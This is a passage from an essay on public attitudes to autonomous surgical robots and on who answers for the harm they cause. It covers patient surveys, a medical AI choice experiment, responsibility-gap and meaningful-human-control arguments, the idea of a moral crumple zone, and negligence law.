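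Their willingness depended heavily on what the robot would control. 43% were that willing to let it control the instruments, but only 14% were that willing to let it control decisions that could leave them disabled. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the process, and all expected the surgeon to be in the room.

The same patient could have several reasons. One 53-year-old woman worried about a computer glitch that the surgeon would notice too late. She also said that a machine could not make her feel safe the way her surgeon and surgical team had. Yet she liked the idea that small hospitals might one day have such robots, because she had travelled four hours for her own care. Better evidence could settle her worry about the glitch, but it would not give her a relationship with a robot. She had built her relationship with the surgeon largely in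 visits before the operation, however, and those could continue even if a robot operated.

Other patients saw the human surgeon as the safety risk. A man who had been fifth or sixth on his surgeon's list for the day said he did not want a tired surgeon, and he thought a robot would not tire. A belief that robots are safer can therefore count in their favour even before there is any proof.

The 56% figure is rough, because with 50 people the usual margin of error runs from about 42% to 70%. Fewer than one in ten of the patients the researchers contacted took part, and the interviewers began by describing several benefits of the technology. The gap between answers about instruments and answers about disabling decisions is more informative, because the same people answered both questions after the same introduction.

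Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, surveyed 1,221 Americans about three kinds of robot: one that only follows the surgeon, a "semiautonomous" one that offers guidance but does nothing without the surgeon's input, and an autonomous one that performs tasks by itself. People viewed both surgeon-controlled kinds more favourably than the autonomous one. Although the paper came out in 2025, the answers date from October 2020 and came from online workers who received 25 cents each. The survey's semiautonomous robot is also much more limited than the one in the Vanderbilt interviews.

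Shen and colleagues' statistical model linked people's attitudes with their beliefs about safety, reliability and lost time. This fits the idea that most people who want a human surgeon are really asking for safety, but supports it only weakly. The questionnaire also covered usefulness and the disapproval of friends and family, but it had no scale for human contact or for disliking machines as such, so the model could not have detected either. The safety and reliability scales were also poor, scoring 0.22 and 0.26 on a standard measure of whether related questions get consistent answers, where 0.7 is respectable.

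Better support comes from *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 508 residents of the United Arab Emirates about surgeon-controlled robots. A third preferred robotic surgery. Compared with people who were unsure whether it was safe, those who thought it safe had three times the odds of preferring it, and those who thought it unsafe had about a twelfth of the odds. No other characteristic that the researchers tested, including age, sex and income, made a clear difference once they allowed for the rest. *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt* describes a similar pattern among patients there, with fear of the robot counting most strongly against robotic surgery. These are correlations, and people who dislike robots for another reason may well call them unsafe too. In the Emirates sample, 61% thought robots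 more precise than surgeons but only 35% thought robotic surgery safe, so many people apparently don't take precision as proof of safety.

The most favourable figures come from a Leiden University survey of 750 Europeans, Jain and Fosch-Villaronga's *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe*. It found that 63% were comfortable to some degree with fully autonomous robots as an alternative to traditional surgery, rising to 88% if the robots were under medical supervision. Most respondents also wanted doctors and hospitals to remain responsible for any harm, which suggests they want recourse.

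Europeans appear keener on autonomous surgery than the Nashville patients only because the two teams counted differently. The Leiden total includes 196 people who were only "slightly" comfortable, while Wu and colleagues left out everyone who was only "somewhat" willing. Without the "slightly" comfortable group, the Leiden total falls to 37%. On this similarly strict count, the Europeans were less enthusiastic, as one would expect when the robot does the whole operation.

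More than half of the Leiden sample was aged 16 to 25, and Jain and Fosch-Villaronga warn that this may have tilted the results. Perhaps it did, but Shen and colleagues found no link between age and attitude, and in the Emirates people over 45 were more likely than younger adults to think robotic surgery safe. The wording worries me more than the age of the sample would

 on its own, because the first question covered two situations at once: a surgeon who takes no part, and a surgeon who supervises. Some of the 63% were presumably picturing a supervised robot already, so the real gap between supervised and unsupervised surgery is probably wider than 25 points.

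### When the results are equal

Testing whether people would still prefer a surgeon if a robot were proven to be as good means telling them the results and letting them choose. *Robot-assisted surgery and artificial intelligence-based tumour diagnostics* (Hölgyesi, Zrubka and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with a survey of 1,400 Hungarians aged 40 and over. Respondents imagined needing a hip replacement and chose between a surgeon and a robot that would perform some phases by itself while a doctor stood ready to switch it off and take over. The survey described the two operations as equally safe, with the same results. A narrow majority, 54.4%, chose the robot.

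The remaining 45.6% chose the surgeon, although the survey had given them no medical reason to. They gained little extra human contact, since a doctor was present in both cases. Presumably they either doubted that the robot was as safe or disliked the idea of it. The survey can't show how many had each reason, and a questionnaire's statement about safety is much less convincing than a large trial or a neighbour's successful operation.

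The Hungarian respondents also had to choose one option or the other. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* reports the answers of 116 patients, most of them at a first consultation, who could say they had no preference. Offered otherwise identical procedures by surgeons they trusted, 73% had no preference, 16% chose robotic assistance and 11% chose surgery without it. This question was easier than the Hungarian one because patients would have a surgeon either way. Still, many people who choose a human when forced to choose may not have a strong preference.

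Hölgyesi and colleagues tested how much respondents cared by asking them to imagine being assigned the option they had rejected and to say what they would pay to switch. About two-thirds of those who wanted a surgeon would pay something. The average was €178, but a few large offers pulled it up, and the median respondent offered between €28 and €84. In the raw figures, people who wanted the robot offered about as much to get it. A modest difference in the surgeons' favour appeared once the researchers adjusted for income and other characteristics.

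The same people were less willing to let software make a diagnosis. Asked to imagine that a scan before the hip operation showed a possible tumour, only 34% wanted an AI rather than a radiologist to interpret it. This time the researchers had not said that the two were equally accurate, which may explain some of the drop. But the drop also matches the Vanderbilt interviews, in which patients trusted a robot with instruments more than with serious decisions.

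No experiment seems to have tested how people respond when the surgeon is removed altogether but the results of the operation stay the same, or whether they still want a human when told that the robot is safer by a stated amount. For now, the best evidence on how people weigh performance against human presence comes from a different part of medicine.

### The Michigan experiment

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs, for a total of 36,000 visit descriptions.

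The visits differed in six features: how well the AI performed, what data it had learned from, whether a clinician was present, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American hospital group) or the local hospital had approved the AI. The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed how likely people were to choose a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
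|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy people | No information about the data | No significant difference |
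| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

The 18.4 points for a clinician understate how strongly people favored the visit with a clinician when only one of the two had one. In about half of the pairs, both visits had a clinician or neither did, so a clinician's presence couldn't affect the choice. The figure implies that in the other half, roughly 68% chose the visit with the clinician, and 32% chose the one without because they liked something else about it.

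Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, and Wadley repeats the point in *The algorithm will see you now?*, a University of Michigan article. That is true when the comparison runs from an AI worse than a general practitioner to one better than a specialist, but nobody is proposing to replace surgeons with a robot at the bottom of that range. Going from specialist level to better than a specialist added only 7.7 points, less than half of what a clinician's presence added. Simply adding up the effects gives 37.5 points for an AI no better than a general practitioner with a clinician present, and 32.5 for an AI better than a specialist with no clinician.

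This sum is rough, because the researchers estimated each feature's average effect and did not test particular combinations. People strongly avoided bad AI, but the sum suggests that many would also have passed up the best AI to keep a clinician. A hospital that read only the headline might wrongly expect patients to choose AI over their doctors as soon as it performed better.

It is less clear why they wanted the clinician. The performance ratings described the AI alone, so respondents might reasonably have expected a clinician to catch some of its mistakes. If so, the 18.4 points partly reflect a belief about safety. When people explained their first choice in their own words, 26% mentioned the AI's performance and 23% mentioned the clinician. Far fewer expressed hostility to AI.

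Diagnosing a rash is also very different from operating. With a rash, the patient is awake, the risk is moderate, and a second visit can usually correct a wrong diagnosis. Higher stakes might make people care more about performance, more about having a clinician there, or both. The experiment shows that people will trade one for the other, but its numbers shouldn't be applied to surgery.

*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study closer to surgery, asked participants in surgical consent consultations to compare a human doctor who gave poorer information with an AI that gave significantly better information but involved no contact with a doctor. On average, they preferred the doctor. This is the clearest evidence that some people value human contact for itself, since the AI's information was better by design. However, the study concerned a conversation, where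 contact probably matters most. Patients under general anaesthetic can't talk to anyone, and the same people might happily let a robot operate after a doctor had explained the operation to them.

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, covers nine studies that compared care from doctors, from AI and from both together. Most patients wanted doctors who used AI, rather than either alone. A smaller group would trust AI alone, particularly when it was more accurate.

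### Laser eye surgery and other real choices

*Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk would choose an eye laser over the steadiest human hand and expects the same shift from hand to machine in the rest of surgery. Some eye surgeons accept the comparison. Marc de Smet calls the laser a form of robotic surgery in *Piecing Together a Solution*, an article from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS) that dates the laser's use to the late 1980s.

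Laser eye surgery does count against the idea that people will never let a machine cut them. Many patients would probably have disliked the thought of a robot operating on their eyes, but they went ahead because the machine was familiar and plainly better at the job. People who object to machines in surgery may often object only to new ones.

But laser patients choose between laser eye surgery, glasses and contact lenses, because no clinic offers a hand-held laser. Anyone who hates the idea can keep wearing glasses, so the people who have the surgery are the ones who didn't mind. A person with bowel cancer can't avoid surgery so easily. Laser patients also still have a surgeon, so their choice doesn't show whether patients would accept surgery without one.

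*Why do patients decline surgical trials?* reports interviews with British bladder cancer patients who had turned down BOLERO, a trial that compared open surgery with keyhole or robotic surgery for removing the bladder. They declined mainly because the trial would have assigned their operation at random, while outside it they could choose. All but one chose keyhole surgery, and robotic surgery where the hospital had it, although one of them later decided against any operation. They made these choices before the trial could establish which operation was better. Human surgeons controlled the robots, so patients who chose robotic surgery were not rejecting surgeons, but they did not insist that the surgeon operate by hand.

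A nurse at one of the hospitals thought the preference was strong because the hospital was already offering patients the robot. Other research supports her. *From expectations to experiences*, a systematic review, found that in several studies patients had no preference or mainly followed their surgeon's recommendation. In one study, 31% of people would choose robotic surgery after ordinary counselling, compared with 75% after an information video. In another, words such as "innovative" made people more likely to choose it regardless of the clinical evidence.

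Even a short demonstration can change people's preferences. Fumagalli, Moniakis and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery*, questioned 109 visitors to a Swiss hospital's neurosurgery open day before and after they watched a spine robot work on a mannequin. The share who would prefer a hospital with such a robot rose from 50.5% to 64.5%. Company representatives were present, and the visitors were hardly typical of the public, but a 14-point change in one visit doesn't suggest strong convictions. A well-publicised death during robotic surgery could shift opinion back.

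People's stated preferences are also only loosely connected to what they do. In the spine survey, 60% of patients said they would recommend robotic surgery to others, but of the 94 who answered whether they had looked for a surgeon who used a robot, only 6 had. Patients who mildly prefer a human surgeon may likewise make little effort to find one.

### Patients who cannot get a surgeon

All of these choices assume that a surgeon is available. Musk's point that great surgeons are scarce matters most for patients who have no surgeon at all. These patients could benefit from a robot that operates less well than a surgeon, as long as the surgery leaves them better off than going untreated.

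In a survey by Elhadi and colleagues, 37% of respondents said they would have robotic surgery if it were the only treatment available, and 31% said they would still refuse. That is a surprising number of refusals, given that a surgeon controls these robots. However, only 38% of the sample understood that, so some of the others may have been refusing an autonomous robot. It is also easier to refuse an operation for a disease one doesn't have. Many would probably reconsider if they were diagnosed, but with 31% refusing, it isn't safe to assume that everyone would.

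Bracic and colleagues see a conflict between what patients want and what would help them, because AI could bring care to places with few clinicians, but not if patients insist on having a clinician present. Their co-author Nicholson Price, a law professor, told Wadley that health systems shouldn't assume that clinicians will have the time or skill to check each case, or that they will be available at all.

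Surgery makes the conflict worse, because a robot in a town without a surgeon would have nobody on hand to take over when it met a bleeding vessel or anatomy it couldn't handle. A distant surgeon could take over through a console, as long as the connection held and the robot's instruments could deal with the problem. Otherwise, the patients with the most to gain from an autonomous robot would also have the least protection if it failed.

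Waiting lists raise a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a patient with a painful hip can be operated on by a robot next month or by a surgeon in nine months. None of the surgery studies described here tested that choice. The Hungarian payments are a hint, since somebody who would pay less than €84 for a surgeon would probably not spend eight extra months in pain for one. But poorer respondents may have offered little because they couldn't afford more, and some might be more willing to wait than to pay.

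A robot would shorten the waiting list only if it saved surgeons' time. One that needs its own surgeon in the room, as all the Vanderbilt patients expected, doesn't reduce the number of surgeons per operation. If it is also slower, as the Johns Hopkins robot was in its preliminary comparison, the list gets longer. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga point out that robotic surgery also currently costs more than conventional surgery, often without better results. The large savings would come from having one surgeon watch several robots, or having no surgeon at all, which are the arrangements patients like least.

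### Who chooses, and who would pay for a human

Patients don't usually decide what equipment a hospital buys. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga argue that hospitals quietly adopted surgical robots while European polls showed that the public was uncomfortable with them. They add that research on trust in a technology normally studies its users, who in this case are doctors. A patient can refuse an operation, but the hospital generally doesn't have to provide another. If the only hip replacement performed by a surgeon is in the next city and the insurer won't cover it, most people will accept the robotic one.

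Hospitals and insurers also see the risks differently than patients do. The illustrative injury rates used earlier were 0.3% for surgeons and half that for a robot. At those rates, choosing the surgeon adds a risk of about 1 in 670 for one patient, who could reasonably accept it in return for a surgeon they know and trust. Across the roughly 750,000 gallbladder removals in the United States each year, the same choice would add more than 1,100 injuries. An insurer that pays for those injuries has a reason to prefer the robot even if most of its customers don't.

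Public opinion sets some limits. Hospitals compete for patients, and a hospital that advertised surgery without surgeons would probably lose many of them at first. Voters can also press governments to require a human in the room. But on the evidence so far, the public mostly wants a surgeon who supervises and makes the serious decisions, which a hospital could provide even if robots did all the cutting.

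The best argument that surgeons will keep operating is that they don't need most patients to prefer them, only enough who will pay for a human. Some people will always want one. In the Hungarian survey on hip replacement, 37 of the 1,400 respondents (2.6%) would have paid more than €560 for a surgeon, which was about a month and a half's income per head among those who preferred one. As a rough estimate, the same share of gallbladder removals in the United States would be nearly 20,000 operations a year, enough for about 200 surgeons doing 100 each. Hungarian hip replacements are a poor guide to American gallbladder removals, but the market would be small but not negligible.

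If a human surgeon cost extra, some patients who wanted one would go without. In the Hungarian survey, 55% of people in the lowest income group chose the surgeon, compared with 38% in the highest. The poorest group would have paid €117 on average and the richest €311, so the people most likely to want a human surgeon were the least able to afford one. Insurers have little reason to pay extra for an operation that is no safer, let alone one that is more dangerous.

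Such a market would also have trouble replacing surgeons as they retire. Trainees learn by operating on patients under a consultant's supervision, which is possible today because ordinary patients have no alternative to a human surgeon. People who pay a premium for a human will presumably want an experienced one. If robots did the routine work, trainees would have few patients left to learn on.

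## Must a human answer for the harm a robot does?

A market for human surgeons would serve only the patients who could pay for one. The argument from accountability is more ambitious, because it would put a person in control of every operation, even when the patient would happily choose the robot. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an operation seriously harms a patient, somebody must answer for it.
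2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. Only a person who controlled the act that did the harm can fairly answer for it.
4. Therefore, a person must control any act that could do serious harm.

Answering for harm here means explaining it to the patient and taking the blame if anyone deserves it. Compensation is separate, since an insurer can pay for an injury without having done anything wrong. According to *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, most authors think it must always be possible to assign responsibility, and responsibility depends mainly on meaningful control over the device. If this argument is right, it applies however well the robot operates. Even a robot that halved the rate of injuries would then be unacceptable if nobody could answer for the rest.

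### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias's *The responsibility gap* gave a name to the problem of who is responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias argued that anyone who switches on an ordinary machine accepts responsibility for the behaviour its operating manual describes. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. This is fair because each party had control over their part, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.

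A neural network's behavior comes from training, which produces a huge set of numbers that its developers can't read as instructions. They can find out what it will do only by testing it, and if it keeps learning while in use, those test results soon go out of date. Even a correctly built machine will make mistakes as it learns. Matthias thought it unjust to blame the maker or the operator for a particular mistake, because neither could have predicted it.

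He also considered the obvious remedy of having an expert check the machine's work. One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because a place that had one wouldn't need the program. The same is true of a surgical robot in a town with no surgeon.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they no longer control a system that learns from experience. The commanding officer sent it into action but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently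 for their commander to control them but are too young to be held responsible. He concluded that using these weapons would be unfair either to the victims, whose deaths nobody would answer for, or to the officer who took the blame.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the objection that there would be nobody to punish, but the second premise seems true of today's surgical robots. The gallbladder robot SRT-H produces its instructions in words, which could help investigators work out what went wrong. Somebody else would still have to explain it to the patient, and the robot couldn't be sorry. Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery*, reason that because nobody can punish a robot, the people who make or operate it are culpable. Matthias and Sparrow would reply that people may well be held culpable for this reason,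 but that it can still be unfair.

Suppose a later version of SRT-H operates on the woman with gallstones. The developers have tested it on thousands of organs, and the surgeon has confirmed that both tubes are in plain view, but the robot cuts the main bile duct. Months later, investigators find that a reflection on the tissue resembled something in the training recordings. Nobody had noticed the resemblance, and no reasonable test would have revealed it. The investigators can explain the injury to the woman, but she cannot fairly blame anyone for it.

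Cases like this are probably rarer than Matthias's argument suggests. SRT-H learned from recordings made beforehand, so its developers can test the same version that will operate. Many of its possible failures are also foreseeable. If a company sold the robot for use on all patients without mentioning that its training had left out crossing arteries, the company would clearly be to blame if the robot cut the wrong tube in a patient with such an artery. The responsibility gap arises only when everyone took reasonable care and the robot still did something nobody could have foreseen.

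Surgeons also injure patients without being at fault, and people don't usually conclude that surgery is immoral. Matthias himself describes a case in which a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow also accepts that wars involve blameless accidents, and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. The first premise is therefore too strong if "answer" means "take the blame". A patient is always owed an explanation, even when nobody did wrong and there is nobody to blame.

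War also differs from surgery in ways that weaken the demand for someone to blame. The bombing in Sparrow's example was deliberate, whereas a robot that cuts the wrong duct has made a mistake. Enemy soldiers never agreed to face the weapon, but a surgical patient can accept a known risk in return for a likely benefit. Her consent doesn't excuse carelessness, and it means little if nobody told her that a robot would be operating.

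### Answering for what one did not control

People often answer for things they did not directly control. The head of a hospital answers for an outbreak of infection on a ward she has never visited, and a consultant answers for a trainee's operation without holding the instruments. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke uses the military chain of command to make a similar argument in reply to Sparrow. Responsibility for an autonomous weapon, Schulzke argues, can be spread among the people who set the conditions for its use.

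In these examples, blame still depends on whether a person controlled something that made the harm more likely, even if that was much earlier. The head of the hospital controls staffing, training and the cleaning budget, and can fairly be blamed for how she manages them. If she had managed them all well, people might still expect her to apologise, but they would have no good reason to think she had done wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame for deciding to drink and drive. A hospital that bought a robot without asking which patients it was suitable for would be in a similar position.

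Weakening the third premise also weakens the conclusion. Somebody must control the decision to use this robot on this patient and understand the risks well enough to make it, but no one has to control each cut. A surgeon could make that decision, but so could another doctor with the right knowledge.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. In a hospital, this might be the medical director. Patients would know whom to turn to, and a director who expected to face them would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before approving the robot. But accepting responsibility in advance would not make the director guilty of an error that nobody could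 have foreseen. She could explain, apologise and even resign, but the injury still wouldn't be her fault.

If a trainee carelessly cuts the wrong duct, the trainee answers for the carelessness and the consultant answers for the supervision. If a robot replaces the trainee, the consultant still answers for the supervision, but nobody in the room can take the trainee's share of responsibility. Much of that share can fairly go to the maker, who chose the training data, decided how much testing was enough and put the robot on sale. The surgeon can be more careful next time, but only the maker can correct the fault in every copy of the software.

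### What meaningful human control would ask of a surgeon

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted to restrict autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control" over them, but did not say exactly what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and began by arguing that having a human in the loop is not enough. A person whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options to control anything.

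A physician's approval doesn't guarantee control over a robot, because the physician may depend on the robot for the information needed to judge its plan. The person who checks the kidney robot's cutting plans, for example, can notice an absurd plan but can't tell whether the robot has estimated the hidden tumour's position correctly. Sparrow raised the same problem about fighter pilots who decide whether to fire based on a computer's identification of the target. Doctors sometimes treat approval as control nonetheless. One gynaecologist, interviewed about an imagined robot for *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, said that a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval.

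Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate this with software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

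A gallbladder robot could fail in the same way. A surgeon clips a tube because she has traced it and knows it drains the gallbladder. A robot trained only on ordinary anatomy might instead rely on where the tube appears on the screen. Both methods pick the same tube in ordinary patients, so the robot could have a perfect record without responding to the surgeon's reason for clipping. One remedy is to restrict where the system works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest keeping self-driving cars in separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. Reserving the robot for patients with ordinary anatomy would serve the same purpose.

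The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If different people have these two kinds of understanding, a gap can arise in which nobody is in control. For example, the robot's engineers might know that it has never encountered a crossing artery but assume that the surgeon will deal with one. The surgeon accepts that she is responsible but overestimates the robot, because nobody has told her about the missing cases.

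To meet this condition, a surgeon would have to do much of her work before the operation. She would need to learn which kinds of patient the developers had tested the robot on, how it behaves when it is uncertain and how quickly she can stop it. She would then have to judge whether her patient was suitable, and refuse to use the robot if she couldn't tell. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a pilot's duty to check the aircraft's systems before relying on them. They add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible, which is hard to reconcile with a maker keeping the robot's test results secret.

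The surgeon would not have to approve every clip, because on this account a person can be in control without being close to the action in space or time. The person who meets the tracing condition could also be a designer rather than a user. Hospitals could therefore give surgeons a demanding role under this theory, but the theory does not show that the role must belong to a surgeon. It is also vague about how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, since it lets the answer depend on the setting, so a hospital could easily decide that a half-day training course was enough.

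In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) try to make the idea more specific to surgery. They propose matching the kind of human control to the robot's level of autonomy and to whether it works on rigid or soft tissue. That seems sensible, since a surgeon can approve the whole plan in advance for bone but not for soft tissue.

More human control could also make the operation worse. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) describes a possible conflict between preserving human control and doing the most good for the patient, particularly in microsurgery and emergency surgery. Suppose a robot injecting a drug into a retinal vein could correct for an eye movement before a surgeon noticed it. Making the robot wait for approval would make it clearer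 who was responsible for the injection, but the needle would be more likely to miss. Most patients would presumably prefer the better injection, and a surgeon could still answer for the decision to let the robot do it.

### The supervisor as a moral crumple zone

Instead of nobody taking the blame, someone may take it without deserving it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

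One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in automated aircraft, which pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot at the controls could feel what the other was doing with them. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, but this plane still had the old ones. The official investigators named several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

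The pilots did make a fatal mistake, but Elish objects that the blame went mostly to those who had the last chance to prevent the crash, rather than to everyone who helped cause it. She also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. A moral crumple zone, which is an injustice to operators, can therefore exist even where the technology is good for passengers.

Devgan's comparison of the supervising surgeon to a person in a Tesla on autopilot is less reassuring in this light. Elish recounts that in 2015 Musk said Tesla's steering software was almost good enough for drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but that they had to keep them there and remained responsible. A surgeon in the same position would do very little of the operation but could still get all the blame.

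Whether this would be unfair depends on what she could have done. SRT-H puts three clips on a tube before cutting it. A surgeon who was watching one robot, with a clear view and a stop button, would see the clips going onto the wrong tube and would have a fair chance to prevent the cut. If she knew the anatomy and did nothing, she would deserve some of the blame. (How often supervisors catch such errors in practice is a separate question, about attention rather than fairness.)

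A consultant following six robots from another city might be looking at a different screen when the first clip went on. The hospital decided how many robots she should watch, and the maker decided what would trigger an alarm. Blaming her for failing to notice the clips would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. She could still fairly answer for accepting a patient she knew to be unsuitable. The clearest case of a moral crumple zone is the surgeon who signs the record of an operation she neither planned nor watched. The patient can find her name on the record, but she can neither explain what happened nor stop it from happening again.

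Blame does not always go to the nearest human. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave six massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish also points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had identified a software fault. A surgeon would have a better chance of fair treatment if investigators had early access to recordings of what the robot had shown her and when. The manufacturer may hold those recordings, and it has an interest in how people interpret them.

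### Whom people hold responsible

The best evidence on how the public would assign blame comes from the iRobotSurgeon survey, reported in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022). The survey ran online throughout 2020 and received 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Each respondent read five stories in which a patient came to harm, and chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible.

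| Who did what | What went wrong | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operated from another country with a teleoperated robot | A major blood vessel was cut, and the surgeon couldn't stop the bleeding with the robot | Operating surgeon, 67.6% |
| A surgeon operated with a robotic telescope that located a blood vessel | The telescope gave the wrong location, and the vessel was cut | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
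| A robot put screws into the spine while the surgeon who had programmed it watched | A screw went into the wrong place, although the programming was correct | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip while the surgeon who had recommended the operation watched | The operation went to plan, but the patient's pain got worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
| A robot performed a cancer operation that it had devised, after a surgeon referred the patient | The robot couldn't manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

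Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots make more of the decisions, but still blame surgeons who had no part in those decisions. They take this as support for the idea of a moral crumple zone. They also emphasise that no majority agreed on whom to blame in either of the two stories with the most autonomous robots.

The stories do not fully support the first of these conclusions. In the hip story, the surgeon recommended an operation that went to plan but left the patient worse off, which suggests that the surgeon's own decision to recommend it was wrong. Even in the cancer story, which the researchers classify as one where the robot made every decision, a surgeon referred the patient. Some respondents may have blamed the surgeon for the recommendation or referral, which the surgeon did control.

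Equipment clearly malfunctioned in the second and third stories but not in the others, and respondents mostly blamed the manufacturer when it did. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the robot's autonomy from the effect of a known fault.

The spine story is a better test of Elish's crumple zone, because the surgeon was supervising and the robot departed from a correct plan. Going by the published totals, only about 24% of respondents held the surgeon most responsible, far fewer than Elish's examples might suggest. But respondents knew that an investigation had cleared the surgeon's programming. In a real case, people may decide whom to blame long before investigators report their findings.

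Few respondents said that nobody was responsible. That was not a listed answer, but they could choose "another party" and explain, and only 308 of the 10,955 answers (2.8%) came with a comment to that effect. Philosophers worry that there will be no suitable person to blame, but most of these respondents chose a party to blame and disagreed about which one. They had to pick a single party, so the disagreement may partly reflect a belief that several shared the responsibility. The sample was also far from representative, since the researchers recruited through their social networks and a website that paid people a dollar each.

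Healthcare workers were slightly more likely than others to blame the surgeon and slightly less likely to blame the manufacturer. This suggests that surgeons can't count on their colleagues to protect them from unfair blame. *Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, describes a similar attitude among people who write about new surgical technology. They stress the surgeon's personal responsibility but admit that it is hard to assign when the machine's workings aren't transparent.

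Hospitals and makers could reduce the disagreement by settling who is responsible for what before anyone is hurt. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that divide responsibilities between buyers and sellers in international trade. A surgeon might answer for choosing the patient, the hospital for the number of robots each supervisor watches, and the maker for how the robot behaves on the anatomy it was sold to handle. This would be fairer than holding whoever was nearest responsible for everything. It would also weaken the case for keeping a surgeon in the room, because a patient could get an honest answer from people who were not there.

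## Who pays when an operation goes wrong

A patient whose bile duct is injured during surgery may need repair operations and months off work. To get compensation, in most countries she has to show that somebody legally owes it to her. Liability law may also affect who operates. If surgeons had to pay whenever a robot made a mistake, that would give manufacturers a reason to keep surgeons nearby and surgeons a reason to refuse the robot.

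### Negligence, hospitals and defective products

A patient who sues a doctor usually claims negligence. She has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done, and that this caused her injury. In English courts, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a doctor normally meets the standard by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion is logical. A surgeon can therefore cut the wrong duct without being negligent, if a competent surgeon might have made the same mistake in the same inflamed tissue. The patient then gets nothing, except in places such as New Zealand that compensate people for treatment injuries regardless of fault.

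As an employer, a hospital has to pay compensation for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose and trained them well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The hospital can also owe compensation for its own negligence, for example if it lets an untrained surgeon use a robot.

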